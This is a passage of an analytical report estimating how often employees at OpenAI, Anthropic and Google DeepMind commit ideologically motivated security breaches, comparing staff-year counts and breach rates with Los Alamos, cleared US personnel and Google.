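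The available survey of effective altruists, summarized in Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, sampled roughly 1,850 people in the movement in 2024. A survey of adherents can show how many of them work at AI companies, but not what share of those companies' staff they make up, unless nearly every adherent answers. If a hypothetical 10% of the respondents had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, they would have been about 2% of the three labs' combined staff. The true share of adherents would be higher, because many of them never took the survey.

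Accelerationists are the only group without a usable figure. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI should advance as quickly as possible. The 51% who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable were more likely to agree. But they were also more likely to give existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who thought AGI avoidable). Expecting very powerful AI seems to make some researchers want to hurry and others afraid, so asking staff what they expect would not separate accelerationists from pessimists.

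### Hiring for the mission

To find out how much applicants care, Anthropic reportedly asks them how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted answering that they would not be happy. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that the money on offer makes it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission.

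The question is good evidence of what Anthropic's managers want but weaker evidence of what its staff believe, because anyone who has read about it can prepare an answer, and some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching. The company also needs many people whose work has little to do with AI safety. When Fore wrote, it had more than 500 vacancies, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering.

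If the question works, it selects for people who believe safety should come before the company's success. Open-source advocates who think Anthropic should publish its weights might answer poorly, or might hide their disagreement. Selection by mission could therefore raise the number of strong believers at a lab while lowering the number whose beliefs conflict with its policies. More of the staff would also be disappointed if the lab ever put its stock price first.

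### Staff-years at three labs

Public headcounts allow a rough estimate of staff-years for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2023, OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 employees and Anthropic from 85 to 300 (Pasricha, *Pro Weekly*). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to its stock-market filing (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). Google DeepMind grew from 2,500 in September 2023 to 5,600 two years later (Woo, *Google DeepMind*, 2025).

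The table assumes steady growth between these dates. It also assumes that OpenAI kept to its hiring plan and that the other two labs stayed at their last reported size.

| Staff-years | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 600 | 200 | 2,600 | 3,400 |
| 2024 | 1,600 | 600 | 3,800 | 6,000 |
| 2025 | 3,300 | 2,200 | 5,200 | 10,700 |
| January–November 2026 | 5,200 | 4,200 | 5,100 | 14,500 |
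| Total | 10,700 | 7,200 | 16,700 | 34,600 |

The total is probably a little high, because fast-growing companies tend to add most of their staff toward the end of a period. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* also gives lower figures for Google DeepMind, 1,917 in 2023 and 4,013 in March 2026, which would reduce the total to about 30,000.

### The cases side by side

No identified employee of these three labs has committed an undisputed ideological breach since the start of 2023. The disputed cases involve five people whom OpenAI fired: Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024, and Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in 2026. Counting all five as ideological insiders means assuming that OpenAI was right about what they did and that belief was their main motive. OpenAI has not publicly alleged that motive.

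Blake Lemoine, who disclosed a chatbot's conversations in 2022, worked at Google outside DeepMind. Counting him brings the total at AI developers to one undisputed case and up to five disputed ones.

| Belief group | Undisputed | Disputed | Who, and how firm the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 0 | 1 | Aschenbrenner, who once worked at a fund linked to the movement |
| Safety pessimists | 0 | Up to 3 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who worked on safety but may not be pessimists |
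| Open-source advocates | 0 | 0 | The person who leaked LLaMA may have been one, but was apparently not a Meta employee |
| Accelerationists | 0 | 0 | None known |
| Another belief | 1 | 0 | Lemoine, who thought a chatbot was sentient |
| Unknown | 0 | 1 | Izmailov, whose views and alleged leak are not public |

The next table compares the three labs with the other workforces. It counts only people whose names are public, so it leaves out the unknown sources of leaks at Google, Microsoft, the newsrooms and the labs themselves. Google's staff-years are based on its headcounts of about 89,000 in 2018 and 181,000 in 2024, and include Google DeepMind's staff.

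| Workforce | Staff-years | Ideological breaches | Other breaches | Open dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1943–1946 | 5,000–10,000 | 3, one of them probable | 1 | 1 well-known resignation; about 70 petitioners in Chicago |
| Cleared US staff, 1990–2015 | 100 million | 13–18 (estimate) | 20–24 (estimate) | No count |
| Google, 2018–2024 | 1 million | 1, plus 5 disputed | 1 | 4,000 and 1,400 signatures; over 100 at sit-ins |
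| Microsoft, 2024–2025 | 228,000 a year | None identified | Not counted | 8 fired after protests |
| Facebook and Twitter, 2014–2021 | No estimate | 1 | 2, one never tried | No count |
| Three newsrooms, 2023–2025 | No estimate | None identified | None identified | At least 1 public critic |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2023–2026 | 30,000–35,000 | 0, plus up to 5 disputed | 1 alleged | Over 1,200 signatures, some from Meta |
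| xAI and ByteDance, 2024–2025 | No estimate | None identified | Up to 4 alleged | No count |

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is accused of hiding a recorder in the company's office. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's family left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyers have said he bought the tickets himself. Nothing in the case concerns beliefs about AI, so it belongs in the column for other breaches.

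Five disputed cases in 34,600 staff-years is about 1.4 per 10,000, roughly 800 times the higher estimate for cleared government staff. The comparison is unfair to the labs because Herbig counted espionage and similar crimes. No prosecutor has charged anyone in the five cases, so the labs' count by her standard is zero. An intelligence analyst who used the wrong messaging app or opened a superior's email might have lost a clearance without entering Herbig's data.

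Google is a better comparison because its disputed cases, like the labs', depend on an employer's decision to fire people. Even with those cases included, Google's rate is about 6 per million staff-years, far below the labs' rate of about 140. But the labs' five cases all come from two investigations at OpenAI, so the difference depends largely on how that company handled two suspected leaks.

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that Anthropic's staff took the danger from AI more seriously. If fear of AI drove breaches, Anthropic should have more of them than OpenAI, yet it has no publicly known case. At OpenAI's disputed rate, Anthropic's 7,200 staff-years would have produced between three and four cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3%. That calculation treats the five people at OpenAI as independent cases. If OpenAI's two investigations are counted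 instead, that chance rises to about 26%. Anthropic may also have dismissed people quietly. The comparison does not support the idea that the most worried workforce is the most dangerous one, but the data are too limited to refute it.

### What an empty record can rule out

Nobody at the three labs is publicly known to have stolen weights, sabotaged a model or secretly altered one because of their beliefs. The true rate could still be above zero, and a statistical shortcut called the rule of three estimates how high it could plausibly be. If the rate is r per staff-year, the chance of seeing no cases in N staff-years is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N.

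Many lab employees work in sales, recruiting or administration. If 20,000 of the staff-years belonged to people with access to something worth stealing or sabotaging, the upper bound would be 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 staff-years. Using all 34,600 staff-years would lower it to about 0.9.

A rate of 1.5 per 10,000 a year would still be alarming. A lab with 5,000 such employees could expect a serious ideological breach about every 16 months. The record so far doesn't rule out a rate that high, but it doesn't show that the true rate is anywhere near it.

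The bound does count against a rate as high as the central estimate for Los Alamos, which was 3 to 6 spies per 10,000 staff-years, leaving out David Greenglass. At that rate, we would expect 6 to 12 cases in 20,000 staff-years, and the chance of seeing none would be at most 1 in 400. But the estimate is based on only three spies, so the true rate at Los Alamos could have been as low as about 0.6 per 10,000. A lab workforce with that rate would have about a 30% chance of having no cases in 20,000 staff-years.

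The bound can't show that lab staff are as trustworthy as people with security clearances, whose estimated rate of ideological breaches is 0.13 to 0.18 per million staff-years. Even if lab staff committed breaches at 100 times the higher rate, 20,000 staff-years would produce only 0.36 cases on average, and there would be a 70% chance of seeing none. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.18 per million would take about 17 million staff-years without a case, or about 900 years for the three labs at their present size.

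### What a belief says about one employee

A security officer usually has to judge individuals, and a belief is a very weak clue for that purpose even if it is common among insiders. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 staff becomes an ideological insider, that half of all staff hold a particular belief, and that 90% of the insiders hold it. Among 100,000 employees, 50,000 would hold the belief, including 9 of the 10 insiders. A believer's chance of being an insider would therefore be 9 in 50,000, or 1.8 in 10,000.

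Someone without the belief has a 0.2 in 10,000 chance of becoming an insider, so in this example believers are nine times as likely to become one. That could matter to a lab deciding how much to spend on security overall. It would help little in deciding whom to watch, because the lab would have to watch half its staff and would still miss one insider in ten.

A rarer belief would be more informative. If only 3% of staff held it (the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry) and 90% of insiders still did, a believer's chance of being an insider would rise to 30 in 10,000. An employer who acted on the belief alone would still be wrong about 997 of every 1,000 believers. Nobody knows the actual figure for insiders, either. Estimating it would require a good sample of ideological insiders from AI labs, and there is no undisputed case at any of the three labs.

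### What could distort the comparison

The biggest problem with the count of zero is that breaches may have gone undetected. The rule of three assumes that any case would have been noticed and made public. If only one breach in five comes to light, the upper bound for 20,000 staff-years rises from 1.5 to 7.5 per 10,000, and we can no longer rule out a rate like that of Los Alamos. Two of the Los Alamos spies escaped public notice for half a century or more, so four years is a short time for breaches to come to light.

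Ideological cases are probably overrepresented among known breaches. A principled leaker usually wants the public to see the material, while someone who sells a secret has reason to keep quiet, as does a company that doesn't want to alarm its investors. A high share of ideological cases among known breaches at AI labs would therefore not by itself show that belief is the main danger.

Weak controls could make any workforce look less trustworthy. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that cameras filmed Alfozan near the executives' conference room, which he had no authority to enter, on several dates before OpenAI found the recorder. The recorder had been there for about two days. Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*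 concluded that AI companies need tighter limits on staff access. If labs had more breaches than defense contractors, easier access might explain the difference just as well as stronger beliefs would.

High pay probably keeps the number of breaches down. Anthropic's personnel costs were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. With an average of about 4,000 employees, that is nearly $800,000 each for six months, much of it in stock. Few people with that much to lose would sell a secret for an ordinary bribe. Pay should do less to deter someone with Frances Haugen's convictions, but it makes it hard to attribute a low number of breaches to shared belief.

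Dissatisfied staff can also leave easily. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compares hiring at the labs to a professional sports draft. A researcher who loses faith in one lab can often move to another within weeks, as Jan Leike did. Los Alamos physicists and Army analysts had no comparable option. If the hiring boom ended, or if every lab adopted a policy that a researcher objected to, resignation would become a less attractive alternative to a breach.

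Time may matter most, because nearly three-quarters of the estimated staff-years fall in 2025 and 2026, so the typical employee in the sample joined recently. Linwei Ding had been at Google for three years before he began copying files, and Haugen had worked at Facebook for more than a year before she contacted a reporter. The models have also become far more powerful, which gives pessimistic staff more reason to fear them and makes them more valuable to steal. A rate measured mostly on new employees, in years when the labs were growing and many staff were becoming rich, could be much too low for a workforce that has had time to become disillusioned.
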